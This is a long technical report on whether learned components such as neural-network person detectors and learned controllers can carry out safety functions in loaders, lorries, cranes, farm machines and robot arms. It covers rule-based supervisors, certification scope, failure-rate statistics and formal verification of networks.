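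*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a safety filter on an undertrained driving network. The network caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it. Each scenario ran five times for 30 seconds, for a total of ten minutes of driving. This shows that a filter can compensate for a bad controller, but ten minutes is far too little to estimate a failure rate for a performance level.

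### Written layers in road vehicles

Developers of automated road vehicles use related designs. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, published a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It defines safe distances in formulas that apply whether or not the vehicle's planner is learned. For a vehicle that follows another, the minimum gap is

d = v·t + ½·p·t² + (v + p·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

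Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle and w the speed of the front vehicle. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at p during its response time t and then brakes at only b, while the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at B. If p and w are zero, the formula becomes the loader's stopping rule.

For two lorries travelling at 80 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, p = 1 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², RSS requires a gap of at least 45 metres. The rear lorry would need 76 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. RSS permits the shorter gap because it assumes the lorry in front cannot stop instantly, an assumption that fails if that lorry hits something solid.

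Other companies describe their safeguards in more general terms. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has an onboard validation layer that checks the trajectories its learned model generates, although it is unclear from the term "validation" how much of the layer is rule-based. Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, combines learned planning with "invariants", rules the planner must follow. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network in the Mercedes-Benz CLA with a conventionally engineered safety stack that runs in parallel. These are the companies' own accounts, not independent tests, but they suggest that firms with strong commercial reasons to rely on learning still see a use for a separate check.

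### When the supervisor depends on learned perception

A supervisor can apply the stopping rule only to objects that its sensors report. Suppose the loader's camera network misses a kneeling surveyor and reports 40 metres of free road. The supervisor compares 40 metres with the required 7.9 and lets the loader drive on. The rule is correct, but its input came from a learned component, the kind it was meant to guard against.

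Many experiments avoid this difficulty by testing how a system responds to a hazard without testing whether it can detect one. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), the filter protected a robot arm even against commands designed to cause collisions, but the researchers assumed that the obstacles' positions were known. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a test with a real heavy lorry behind a sharply braking vehicle. The lorry's controller received a recording of the other vehicle's position, speed and acceleration as if it had arrived by radio, and a human driver steered.

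The usual reply to the objection that a rule-based supervisor may rely on learned perception is to give the supervisor its own sensors. An error in the neural network that processes camera images does not affect a laser scanner with a fixed distance rule. Some functions, such as speed limits and tip-over protection, need only simple sensors and so do not require learned perception.

*Certified Control* proposes another approach, in which the main controller must provide evidence that its command is safe and a small monitor only checks that evidence. For example, a learned controller might select laser readings that show a clear path, and the monitor would use written rules to check that those readings cover the path. Checking such evidence is much easier than finding it.

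Neither solution helps if no simple rule can detect the hazard from the raw sensor data, as with a person lying below the scanner's height limit. In such a case, supervision can completely contain a learned controller without settling whether the obstacle stop may include a learned detector.

### The price of caution

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields need a model, a known safe set or an outside supervisor, and that a poorly designed shield can make the system too conservative. If the loader has 10 metres free, the stopping rule allows 23 km/h on dry ground and 17 km/h on wet ground. A manufacturer who always assumes wet ground gives up about a quarter of the allowed speed on dry days. A manufacturer who switches between the two limits needs a way to tell when the ground is wet, and that becomes part of the safety function.

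A supervisor can enforce safety limits without intervening too readily. Auto GCAS intervenes only after a human pilot would have reacted, so it rarely interferes with a mission. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter with a single parameter that sets how aggressively it intervenes. The filter guarantees that the system respects its limits as long as disturbances stay within assumed bounds. The researchers also offer a learned approximation for computers too slow to run the exact version, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version. In a test with the filter active, a robot arm completed more than 25 back-and-forth movements in under four minutes, which the researchers cite as evidence that the filter was not overly cautious.

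Giving the learned controller more freedom often requires a more detailed model in the supervisor. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter that let miniature race cars drive aggressively by predicting their movements with a nonlinear model that included tyre forces. A loader manufacturer could similarly model a bucket full of wet rock. But every added term is another parameter to measure and another assumption to review, so the supervisor gradually loses the simplicity that justified it.

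The learned controller can also make matters worse by repeatedly attempting unsafe actions. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), earlier studies found that this may happen when the controller is unaware of the filter. The loader would then keep accelerating and braking at the edge of its safe set, wasting time and increasing the demands on the obstacle stop. The paper proposes training the controller with the filter in place, and proves that such a controller can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof concerns long-run training and does not measure tonnes per hour, but it is a good answer to the claim that supervision always reduces performance below what a safe controller could achieve.

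### Machines for which standstill is not safe

For the loader, the backup controller can usually just brake. But a driverless lorry that stops in the middle lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. To reach the hard shoulder from 80 km/h while slowing at a gentle 1 m/s², the lorry has to keep steering for 22 seconds and nearly 250 metres. The backup controller therefore has to find the lane and the shoulder, and check for traffic beside the lorry. If it needs a neural network for this, the manufacturer has to justify the network's reliability after all.

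Hobbs and colleagues explain that a backup manoeuvre can end in a movement that the machine can safely repeat, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane or an orbit for a spacecraft, instead of a standstill. The F-16's backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. A lorry has no equivalent, since it eventually has to leave the traffic, but its safe set can take the available fallbacks into account. The supervisor might allow a high speed only where there is a hard shoulder, or keep the lorry out of a long tunnel when one of its sensors is faulty. Braking in the lane would remain as a last resort. This reduces the problem, but it also shrinks the operating domain and makes the supervisor more complicated.

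Cranes have a different problem because the load can keep swinging after the crane stops. *A Geometric Model with Stochastic Error for Abnormal Motion Detection* (2024) describes collisions caused by excessive swing as a main safety concern for portal cranes in seaports, and notes that the rope is never completely still. On a mobile crane, a swinging load can also tip the machine over.

In *Mitigating Dynamic Tip-Over during Mobile Crane Slewing using Input Shaping*, Kaur (2025) reduced the swing with a rule-based method. Input shaping splits a command into parts and times them so that the swing from one part cancels the swing from another. The only information it needs about the crane is the rope length. In simulations and experiments, it shortened slewing, the sideways rotation of the crane, by at least 38%. With a human operator, shaping cut task time by 13% and peak swing by 18%. Large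 swings tipped the crane over without shaping, but it did not tip over when shaping was used. The rule-based layer improved both safety and performance here, so a safety limit does not always slow the work down.

Shaping is still not an ideal emergency stop, because it reduces the load's swing but lets the load travel further. If a crane moving a load at 2 m/s on a 10-metre rope stops dead, the load swings about 2 metres further before swinging back, and keeps swinging. In a simple shaped stop, the crane immediately halves its speed and stops completely half a swing cycle later, after 3.2 seconds. The load then hangs still and the rope's greatest angle is half as large, but the load has travelled 3.2 metres instead of 2. An abrupt stop may therefore be better when a person is standing 3 metres in front of the load, and a shaped stop when the crane is close to tipping over. The supervisor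 can apply either rule reliably, but engineers have to decide beforehand which hazard takes priority.

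## The case for letting learned components carry out safety functions

The strongest argument for learned safety functions is that a supervisor can apply its rules only to hazards it can detect, and engineers cannot describe every hazard in a short rule. The main example is detecting people around mobile machines, because a trained network, unlike a distance rule, can tell a person from a heap of gravel.

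Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, add in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026) that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. They argue that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, such as one for what defines a human, but that the lack of a specification also makes its results hard to test.

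### Where a distance threshold fails

A rule-based obstacle stop treats every object as a possible person, so it needs only the distance to the object, which several kinds of sensor can measure.

| Sensor | What it measures | Difficulty on an open site |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Distance to the first surface the beam meets, often in a single plane | Dust and plants reflect the beam, and people below the plane go unseen |
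| Radar | Distance and speed of whatever reflects radio waves | It sees through dust, but a person reflects far less than a steel machine nearby |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Distance to whatever reflects sound | The range is short |
| Radio tag | Whether a tag is near, and in some systems how far away | People without a working tag go unseen |
| Camera with a trained network | Image patterns that resemble people in the training data | Darkness, dirt on the lens, unfamiliar postures and clothing |

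Manufacturers can buy distance sensors with demanding safety ratings. Pepperl+Fuchs offers radar and ultrasonic sensors for outdoor mobile machines that reach PL c with one channel and PL d with two. A Leuze safety radar is certified at PL d and 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Laser scanners have also moved outdoors, where they must work in fog, rain or snow, according to TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use*.

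These ratings describe how dependably a sensor reports an object, not whether the machine should stop for it. Uneven ground alone can cause mistakes. Suppose the quarry loader carries a scanner 30 centimetres above the ground. Where the ground ahead rises by 3 degrees, the beam hits it after 5.7 metres, so a rule that brakes for anything within 7.9 metres stops the loader for an empty slope. Where the ground falls by 3 degrees, the beam is 71 centimetres above it at 7.9 metres and can pass over a crouching child.

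A pile of rock causes a worse problem, because the loader has to drive its bucket into it. The engineer must mute the obstacle stop there, which means suspending it under defined conditions, so the stop no longer protects a mechanic standing at the pile. The Leuze certificate lists muting as a safety function with a failure rate of 5.13 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which covers faults in the muting function but not whether anyone is at the pile.

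Tractors and harvesters work for hours with crops close around them. In tall maize, a scanner gets much the same distance reading from the nearest plants as from a person standing among them. Dust in a laser scanner's beam can produce a similar reading for a few seconds at a time. Engineers can make the scanner ignore weak or brief reflections, but each such filter could also make it miss a person.

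Unnecessary stops cost money and can also make machinery less safe. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, reports that laser barriers react to passing carts and even drops of water. It also describes technicians who unscrew one half of a fence's electromagnetic lock and attach it permanently to the other half so that the machine runs with the gate open. The article promotes a camera system that would replace the fence and gives no figures on how often technicians do this, but its point is fair, since a protective device gives no protection when people bypass it.

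### What a classifier adds

A learned classifier can let a machine treat people differently from other objects, whereas a distance rule would make it stop for both. DGUV Test checks for this ability in its 2026 test of person detectors by placing a cylinder up to a metre high in at least ten positions, with and without a covering in a high-visibility colour. The detector must never report the cylinder as a person.

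Laser scanners cannot tell people from other moving objects, so conventional safety systems slow a robot arm for all of them. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) instead used neural networks to locate a person, or individual body parts, in images with depth information. Written rules then set the arm's speed according to its distance from the person and how much force each body part can withstand. In a screw-driving task, the arm finished up to 15% faster than with conventional safety technology.

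The arrangement is partly rule-based because the network supplies only the position, so a reviewer could still check the limits on speed and force. Bricher and Müller state that theirs is a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, with few test subjects and a single type of task. The time saved also depends on trusting the network, because the arm runs faster when the network detects nobody close. If the network misses someone, the arm will be moving faster near that person than it would without the network.

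On the loader, the benefit would be larger than a few per cent of cycle time. With a working classifier, the obstacle stop could stay active at the rock pile and brake only if someone is standing there, whereas a threshold rule has to be switched off at the pile. The choice there is therefore between an imperfect learned detector and no detector, so a manufacturer does not make the loader safer by refusing the learned one.

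### People on open farmland

Detecting people can be a demanding task for driverless farm machinery. Under KAN's 2025 requirements, detection must cover children and people with impaired abilities, and the test dummies must represent both children and adults, in postures that include lying down.

The danger zone also changes during the work. KAN points out that another machine may drive into the area, and applies its criteria to the tractor and its implement together. If a tractor pulls a seed drill 6 metres wide, someone well clear of the tractor may still be in the drill's path. The tractor therefore has to detect the implement and must not move off if the combination is unsafe. A written rule could check whether the combination is safe if the implement identified itself electronically.

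A detection threshold low enough to register a child lying in a field of wheat also registers the wheat, and farmers cannot ask every walker to wear a tag. KAN's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025), an article by Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, recommends clear working areas, signs and training for the risks that technical measures cannot cover, but such site rules are of little help here because they mainly reach employees.

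Keeping driverless machines off open land also carries safety risks. According to KAN, at least half of all accidents on manually operated farm machinery happen when people climb on or off. A driverless tractor could avoid many of these accidents. If only a learned detector can make the tractor safe enough for open land, those accidents would continue under a ban on learned detectors.

KAN does not draw that conclusion. In its paper, it allows for machines that include AI but requires safety-related sensors to follow recognised good practice. Its verdict that current assistance systems are insufficient does not rule out a better detector, learned or not. The verdict also shows that the argument from necessity is incomplete, because proving that a rule cannot do the job does not prove that a network can do it well enough.

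### How Fraunhofer IKS developed a person detector

The Fraunhofer team tried to find out what "well enough" requires by applying the AI lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, a car industry document, to a factory machine. In their example, a robot arm works in a hall with people and driverless transport vehicles moving about. The arm must stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes.

A risk assessment led Kurzidem and colleagues to require that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker be improbable. They therefore required the network to miss people rarely enough within the operating domain to satisfy PL b, which they set at fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They described the operating domain through individual conditions, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. They consider a complete specification infeasible at the start, so they revise the requirements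 in every round of development.

Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth images from different angles, so that two could compensate if a box blocked the third. The team looked for scenes in which common detectors fail and added more whenever it found a new weakness. Both the team and TR 5469 warn that uneven lighting in the images can cause bias.

The researchers used publicly available object detectors and added a conventional motion detector as a fallback. The motion detector can detect someone whom the network misses because of an unusual posture. But it misses an unconscious person, who is among those most in need of protection, because that person does not move. It also stops the arm for moving transport vehicles unless the network identifies them correctly.

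**Evaluation.** The test set had 2,520 images with 7,532 marked people, and the network missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. The team had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered by clothing, so the figure does not describe an ordinary working day. It is still far from the requirement. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the system combined several consecutive images and missed a person only when it missed them in every one:

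0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is n = 9, which gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Kurzidem and colleagues note that the calculation holds only if the errors in the nine images are statistically independent. Their example of the problem is a person bending down to tie a shoe, who looks almost the same in the ninth image as in the first. A network that misses the person in the first image will probably miss them in all nine. If one person in 1,000 is in a posture that the network never recognises, the system misses at least one person in 1,000, however many images it combines.

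The units do not match either, because the left side is a probability per group of nine images and the right side is a rate per hour. If three people an hour walk into the arm's reach and the first nine images decide whether it stops, the expected number of missed people is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly above the limit. With one person an hour, the system would meet the limit. The calculation therefore needs a figure for how often people enter, which the paper does not include.

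Combining images can also increase false alarms and delay the response. If the network mistakes an object for a person in 1% of images, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in nine images is 8.6%. At 30 images a second, nine images take 0.3 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a slow arm, but a loader at 20 km/h travels another 1.7 metres in that time.

The team sorted the dangerous errors into three groups. They chose several camera views to deal with hidden people and the motion detector to deal with unusual postures. For unexpected appearances, such as a fire-protection suit, they suggested more varied training images. If no remedy works, the developers have to renegotiate the safety requirement, for example by changing how people and machines share the space. The team had not yet implemented the remedies and tested them in another round.

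Kurzidem and colleagues, like TR 5469, caution against relying on overall scores. They recommend that developers count missed people directly and test specific properties, such as whether tiny disturbances in an image cause more than 0.01% new errors. Much of the work is still manual, including looking through images one by one for patterns in the failures.

Fraunhofer IKS's own publicity is inconsistent about what the camera system can replace. *PROTECT* describes a prototype that surpasses measures such as light barriers, but *Safety Net* presents the system as an assistance system used in addition to them. The second description fits the published figures better.

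### Which part of the chain a certificate covers

Products that use a neural network to recognise people or hands are already on sale. The best-documented case is a hand detector for a sliding table saw made by the Altendorf Group. When the network detects a hand near the blade, the blade drops below the table within a fraction of a second. IFA (2024) examined the system with different skin colours, tattoos, dirt, lighting and hand positions, and it passed. The network does not learn during operation, and the saw will not start until the system has recognised both of the operator's hands.

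IFA nevertheless classed it as an assistance system, not a protective device. A protective device would need proof that the system recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA says is impossible with machine learning. The saw must therefore keep its conventional blade guard, although IFA reports that users often adjust such guards wrongly, causing serious hand injuries.

The manufacturer, Altendorf Group (2022), lists three conditions for certification: the system must work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, reach PL c and detect hands with appropriate reliability. Because detection reliability is a separate condition, PL c probably covers the electronics and the blade mechanism but not how often the network recognises a hand.

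Supporters of learned components can fairly object that IFA's test is stricter than the one for conventional sensors. No laser scanner detects every person in every situation. Its manufacturer only has to prove that it detects objects of a stated size within a stated zone, so someone lying below the beam is not covered. Similarly, exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair gives PL d for detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above the sensor's detection limit, without requiring the sensor to tell them apart. But a machine builder knows what a conventional sensor's specification leaves out and can add a second sensor at ground level, whereas nobody can draw up an equally short list of the hands that a network will miss.

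In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech manufacturer Invanta claims that its camera sensor, NeuraSafe, is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor uses a neural network to recognise people and stops a machine when someone is in a critical zone. Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. Neither account specifies whether the assessors rated the network's ability to recognise people or only the computer and software around it. Without knowing the certificate's scope, a buyer cannot treat SIL 1 as a limit on how often the sensor misses someone.

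Sonair makes a competing claim. According to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*, the company's ultrasonic sensor provides a certified form of perception that no combination of cameras and AI currently offers. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. Both claims can be true if Sonair means certification to PL d or SIL 2, the level of its own sensor, or if Invanta's certificate does not cover recognition. No maker of a learned person detector appeared to have published a certificate for PL d or SIL 2 by early October 2026.

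Other labels sound similar but cover something else:

- The construction industry's accident insurer certified a learned camera from LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* in March 2025, under DGUV Test's principles for assistance systems. LUIS Technology also advertises a "safe" microcontroller under the car standard ISO 26262, which concerns the chip.
- SICK sells a stereo camera for mobile machines whose network classifies people. Vollmuth, in *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*, describes selective warnings and tests against vibration and electromagnetic interference, but mentions no PL or SIL.
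- Mantis Robotics (2026) advertises a robot arm with "Physical AI" and 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d. Its object detection is based on range, and nothing in the announcement indicates that the certified functions are learned.

In the construction machinery market, person detection is still mainly a driver aid. Netzwerk Baumaschinen's German industry guide *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), which also covers quarrying, describes its subject as camera and assistance systems.

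### Judging a system by its results

Some developers argue for using learned components beyond person detection. Tesla and the British company Wayve train large networks to turn sensor data into driving decisions instead of writing a rule for each traffic situation. Supporters of this end-to-end approach consider hand-written rules brittle. A rule for wet ground may conflict with a rule for slopes, and neither covers a frozen slope that nobody anticipated. Supporters would judge a machine by how many people it injures, whether or not anyone can read its logic.

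NVIDIA similarly argues that traditional safety methods suit structured environments but no longer work when robots leave their cages, so robot safety has to rely on AI. The company sells the computers that such AI needs, and it says it has a leading role in the groups that write IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The moral argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose that a fleet with rule-based detection injures four people in ten million hours, and a fleet with learned detection injures one. Insisting on readable logic would then mean three more injuries. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to the safety engineers' mailing list, argues that an engineer who uses AI for safety today has to explain why they took the risk, but may one day have to explain why they did not use it when it would have prevented an accident.

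Even strong believers in learning keep some rule-based protection. New cars in the European Union and the United States must have electronic stability control, so conventional logic still corrects a skid in a Tesla or in a production car with Wayve's software. NVIDIA's robot computer includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power supply and clock, physically isolated from the part that runs the networks. This hardware is suitable for SIL 3.

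Agility Robotics, the first launch partner for NVIDIA's robot platform, follows the same pattern with its humanoid Digit 5. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the robot's sensors and AI detect people, and a separate safety controller makes it respond when someone comes too close. The robot can step aside, stand still or sit down. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* quotes the company's technology chief, who wants to move beyond robots that switch off and then need a restart. He also says Agility is still building its safety case.

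Designers of construction machines with learned components have been similarly cautious. Lorentz and colleagues' skid-steer loader has mechanical safeguards, and *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* proposes a check for excavators. This does not prove that learned safety functions cannot work, but it does mean that these machines' results don't come from learning alone.

A better average also does not show that a machine controls its rare dangerous failures. Suppose a rule-based stop fails in one encounter out of 200, whoever is in the way, while a learned detector recognises every adult but no small children. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a small child, the learned detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, which is five times better on average. But the chance that the machine fails to stop for a small child has risen from 0.5% to 100%. The DGUV Test procedure would not reveal this failure,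 because its test persons are at least 1.50 metres tall.

A developer can answer by reporting results separately for children and for people who kneel, lie down or wear unusual clothing. Anyone who wants to judge by outcomes should demand this. But it helps only with groups that someone has thought to count, and the rarest groups provide the fewest encounters. The record also applies only to the version of the network that produced it. If the developer retrains the network to recognise children and updates every machine overnight, the fleet's good record with adults comes from a network no longer in use.

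## Can a learned component be verified to the level a safety function needs?

A network's field record applies only to the version that produced it, so a manufacturer has to show that the version now in the machine is dependable enough. The three positions first disagree about whether this is possible. DGUV Test keeps learned components out of safety functions largely because it doubts that assessors can prove enough about them. Engineers who put a supervisor around a learned controller don't have to show that the controller is dependable enough, but they do have to show it for any learned sensor the supervisor relies on. Those who want learned components to carry out safety functions need such proof to be possible.

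### What engineers can show about written software

Engineers also justify conventional safety software by compliance with IEC 61508 rather than by failure statistics, because nobody can in general quantify systematic failures. According to the IEC's draft third edition, the requirements for avoiding such failures are based on industry experience and judgement. A developer who meets them can claim a "systematic capability", which expresses confidence in the software, not a measured failure rate.

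Aviation engineers similarly leave errors in conventional software out of their fault trees, the diagrams that combine the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of a hazard, though this is only the normal practice. Pai instead enters a neural network's misses as a probability, and expects regulators to require failure targets for learned components on top of a rigorous development process. A neural network may therefore have to meet a numerical target that conventional software in the same system does not.

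Supporters of learned components can fairly call this a double standard. Their opponents reply that written software has earned the exemption, because review and testing work on it and lose much of their force on trained parameters. Morikawa and Matsubara list where the usual activities break down:

- Engineers cannot fully specify the required behaviour, so the tests they derive from the specification are incomplete too.
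- They cannot trace a requirement to the parameters that fulfil it.
- They cannot review or test the inside of the network exhaustively. If they skip these steps, it is doubtful whether tests of the complete system are enough.
- In 2020, no standard process existed for controlling risks during training. ISO/PAS 8800 has since narrowed this gap for road vehicles.

A neural network can meet test coverage requirements with tests that show little about its safety. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, mention that the aviation software standard requires tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision. In a rule-based obstacle stop, those conditions are the safety logic. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplications and additions in a loop, so a few images can execute every line and reveal almost nothing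 about whether the network recognises people.

Some conventional methods remain fully useful for checking the software that trains and runs the network, where they catch errors such as division by zero (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*). They are poorly suited to finding gaps in the training data.

Methods for explaining networks fill only part of the gap. Morikawa and Matsubara judged four of them against the activities in their list, and none fully covered any activity. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and concluded that no certification method yet existed for machine-learning systems. They attributed this to the way such systems get their rules, which means a specification must cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

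### Counting failure-free hours

If reviewers cannot check the network, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random with a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a manufacturer needs a failure-free run so long that a machine with exactly this rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

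e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The table applies this to a fleet of 100 machines that each work 5,000 hours a year. The last column gives the time needed if one dangerous failure occurs during the count.

| Rate to be shown | Level | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet | Time with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | PL c | 1 million | 2 years | 3.2 years |
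| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | PL d, SIL 2 | 3 million | 6 years | 9.5 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | PL e, SIL 3 | 30 million | 60 years | 95 years |

These figures apply if the network may use the whole allowance for the safety function. If the brakes and the computer need half of it, the times double.

The count is also accurate only if somebody notices every failure. When a loader's network fails to detect a mechanic standing just outside the loader's path, nobody is hurt and the log shows another failure-free hour. To catch such misses, the manufacturer needs a second sensor or people who check the recordings.

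For a person detector, the number of encounters matters more than the number of hours. If someone enters the loader's path once every ten hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in 100,000 encounters, and the 3 million hours contain about 300,000 encounters. A test team could stage that many in 5,000 hours at one a minute. But the encounters would not be independent evidence if the same 20 testers kept crossing the same yard in the same jackets.

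Testers also choose the mix of conditions in staged tests. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in daylight and 10% at dusk. It would miss 5.5% on a test set that is half dusk, but 1.9% at a site where one encounter in ten happens at dusk. Burton argues that nobody can fully describe the mix of inputs for a system as complex as an automated vehicle, so any measured failure rate remains an approximation. A lower target failure rate requires a more precise estimate.

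### Whether retraining resets the count

Strictly speaking, retraining resets the count of operating hours to zero, because developers then have to validate the whole network again. If the manufacturer of the 100-machine fleet retrains every month, each version runs for about 42,000 hours in total. Even with no failures, this shows only that the failure rate is below 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to PL a.

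A manufacturer who instead freezes the network for six years can complete the count for PL d, but the network will then be six years old, and the quarry, the vehicles and the workers' clothing may all have changed.

Hand-written software has the same problem in principle, since a changed program has no track record of its own, but a programmer can usually retest only the functions the change affects.

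The manufacturer can keep part of the record by running the new version on recorded sensor data from every past encounter and counting the misses. This suits a detector, since the people in the recordings would mostly have looked the same whichever version was running. It suits a learned controller less well, because different steering would have produced different images. The developers must keep these recordings out of the training data, or the network may have memorised them. If they try 50 versions on the same recordings and keep the best, its score will be too favourable.

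Morikawa and Matsubara list "proven in use" as one of five safety concepts for learned components, and cite clauses on it in IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO 13849. The claim is plausible for a frozen model at stable sites, but a supplier that updates its model often would have to support it more with replayed recordings than with hours in the field.

### Images and channels that fail together

Designers often try to reach a demanding target by combining several weaker results. Pai gives the example of an aircraft braking aid whose network looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The aid is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if at least 6 contain a detection. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the aid fails in about 0.5 of 10,000 operations, which is within the target.

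The misses are not independent, as with the nine consecutive images in the Fraunhofer IKS person detector. Suppose that on one taxi operation in 1,000 the sign is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images. The aid then fails at least once in 1,000 operations, five times the permitted rate. But the miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.09%, a difference few test reports would show.

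Pai accepts assuming independence when setting the network's target, but not when verifying that the network meets it. The distinction matters because someone could easily use the same formula for both. Pai also calculates that developers would need at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points. A camera recording 30 images a second captures that many images in 15 minutes, but they may show only a few dozen signs. The target is also easier than a driverless loader's would be, because the pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign.

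A second channel has the same weakness. If two channels each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a share s of each channel's misses p is common to both, the probability becomes

P(both miss) = s·p + ((1 − s)·p)²

With p = 0.001 and s = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The two channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as independent channels would. Reducing the shared misses from 10% to 1% helps about as much as cutting both channels' miss rates by a factor of ten.

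For two copies of one frozen network that receive the same image, s is 100% and the second copy adds nothing. Two different networks do better, but they may still share misses if developers trained both on the same photographs or the same people labelled the images. The 10% in the example is an assumption. A manufacturer would have to measure the share for its own pair of channels, which would take tens of thousands of encounters because joint misses are rare.

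Morikawa and Matsubara's design uses three learned components and depends heavily on their failing independently. They borrow the idea from ISO 26262, which treats a hazard as adequately controlled if it takes three or more independent hardware faults to cause it. Three networks with similar training data may not fail independently. A laser scanner and a camera network make a better pair because clothing and posture affect them differently, although thick dust can still make both fail.

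### What a formal proof covers

In formal verification, the engineer describes a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program tries to prove, without sampling, that no input in the set violates the condition. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

A toy network with two neurons shows how this works. It receives one sensor reading x between 0 and 2. Its neurons calculate a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and its speed command in km/h is

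v = 4 + 2a − 2b

The aim is to prove that v never exceeds 7. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, this shows only that v is at most 8, which is too high to prove the limit. The program then splits the problem at x = 1. Below that point, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so v is at most 6. Above it, both neurons are active and the formula becomes 4 + 2x − 2(x − 1), which is always 6. The command therefore stays at or below 6 km/h for every possible reading, including untested ones.

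Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

The classic example of neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that when researchers first tried to prove ten properties of these networks, individual checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

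Progress since then has been substantial. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 groups of problems, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still called neural network verification an open problem. In 2026, the best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

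The success rate means little unless the reader knows which properties the programs had to prove. The table lists some of the networks in the 2026 competition and the properties set for them, whether or not the programs proved them.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set bounds, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
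| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight values |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One given image, with each colour value changed by at most 1 level out of 255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One given view, with the camera moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | One given image, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

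Verification programs can attempt very large networks, but only for small changes around a single image. A camera on a working loader vibrates by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre. For small networks with a few inputs, the properties they check can cover everything the machine might encounter within its stated limits.

The safety certificates are the most relevant to machinery. They combine a controller, a model of the machine's movement and a learned function that marks the safe states. A proof shows that the machine, as modelled, never leaves the safe states if it starts in one. An engineer could use such a proof for a learned version of the supervisor's safe set, as long as the machine can be described by a handful of numbers and the model of its movement is accurate.

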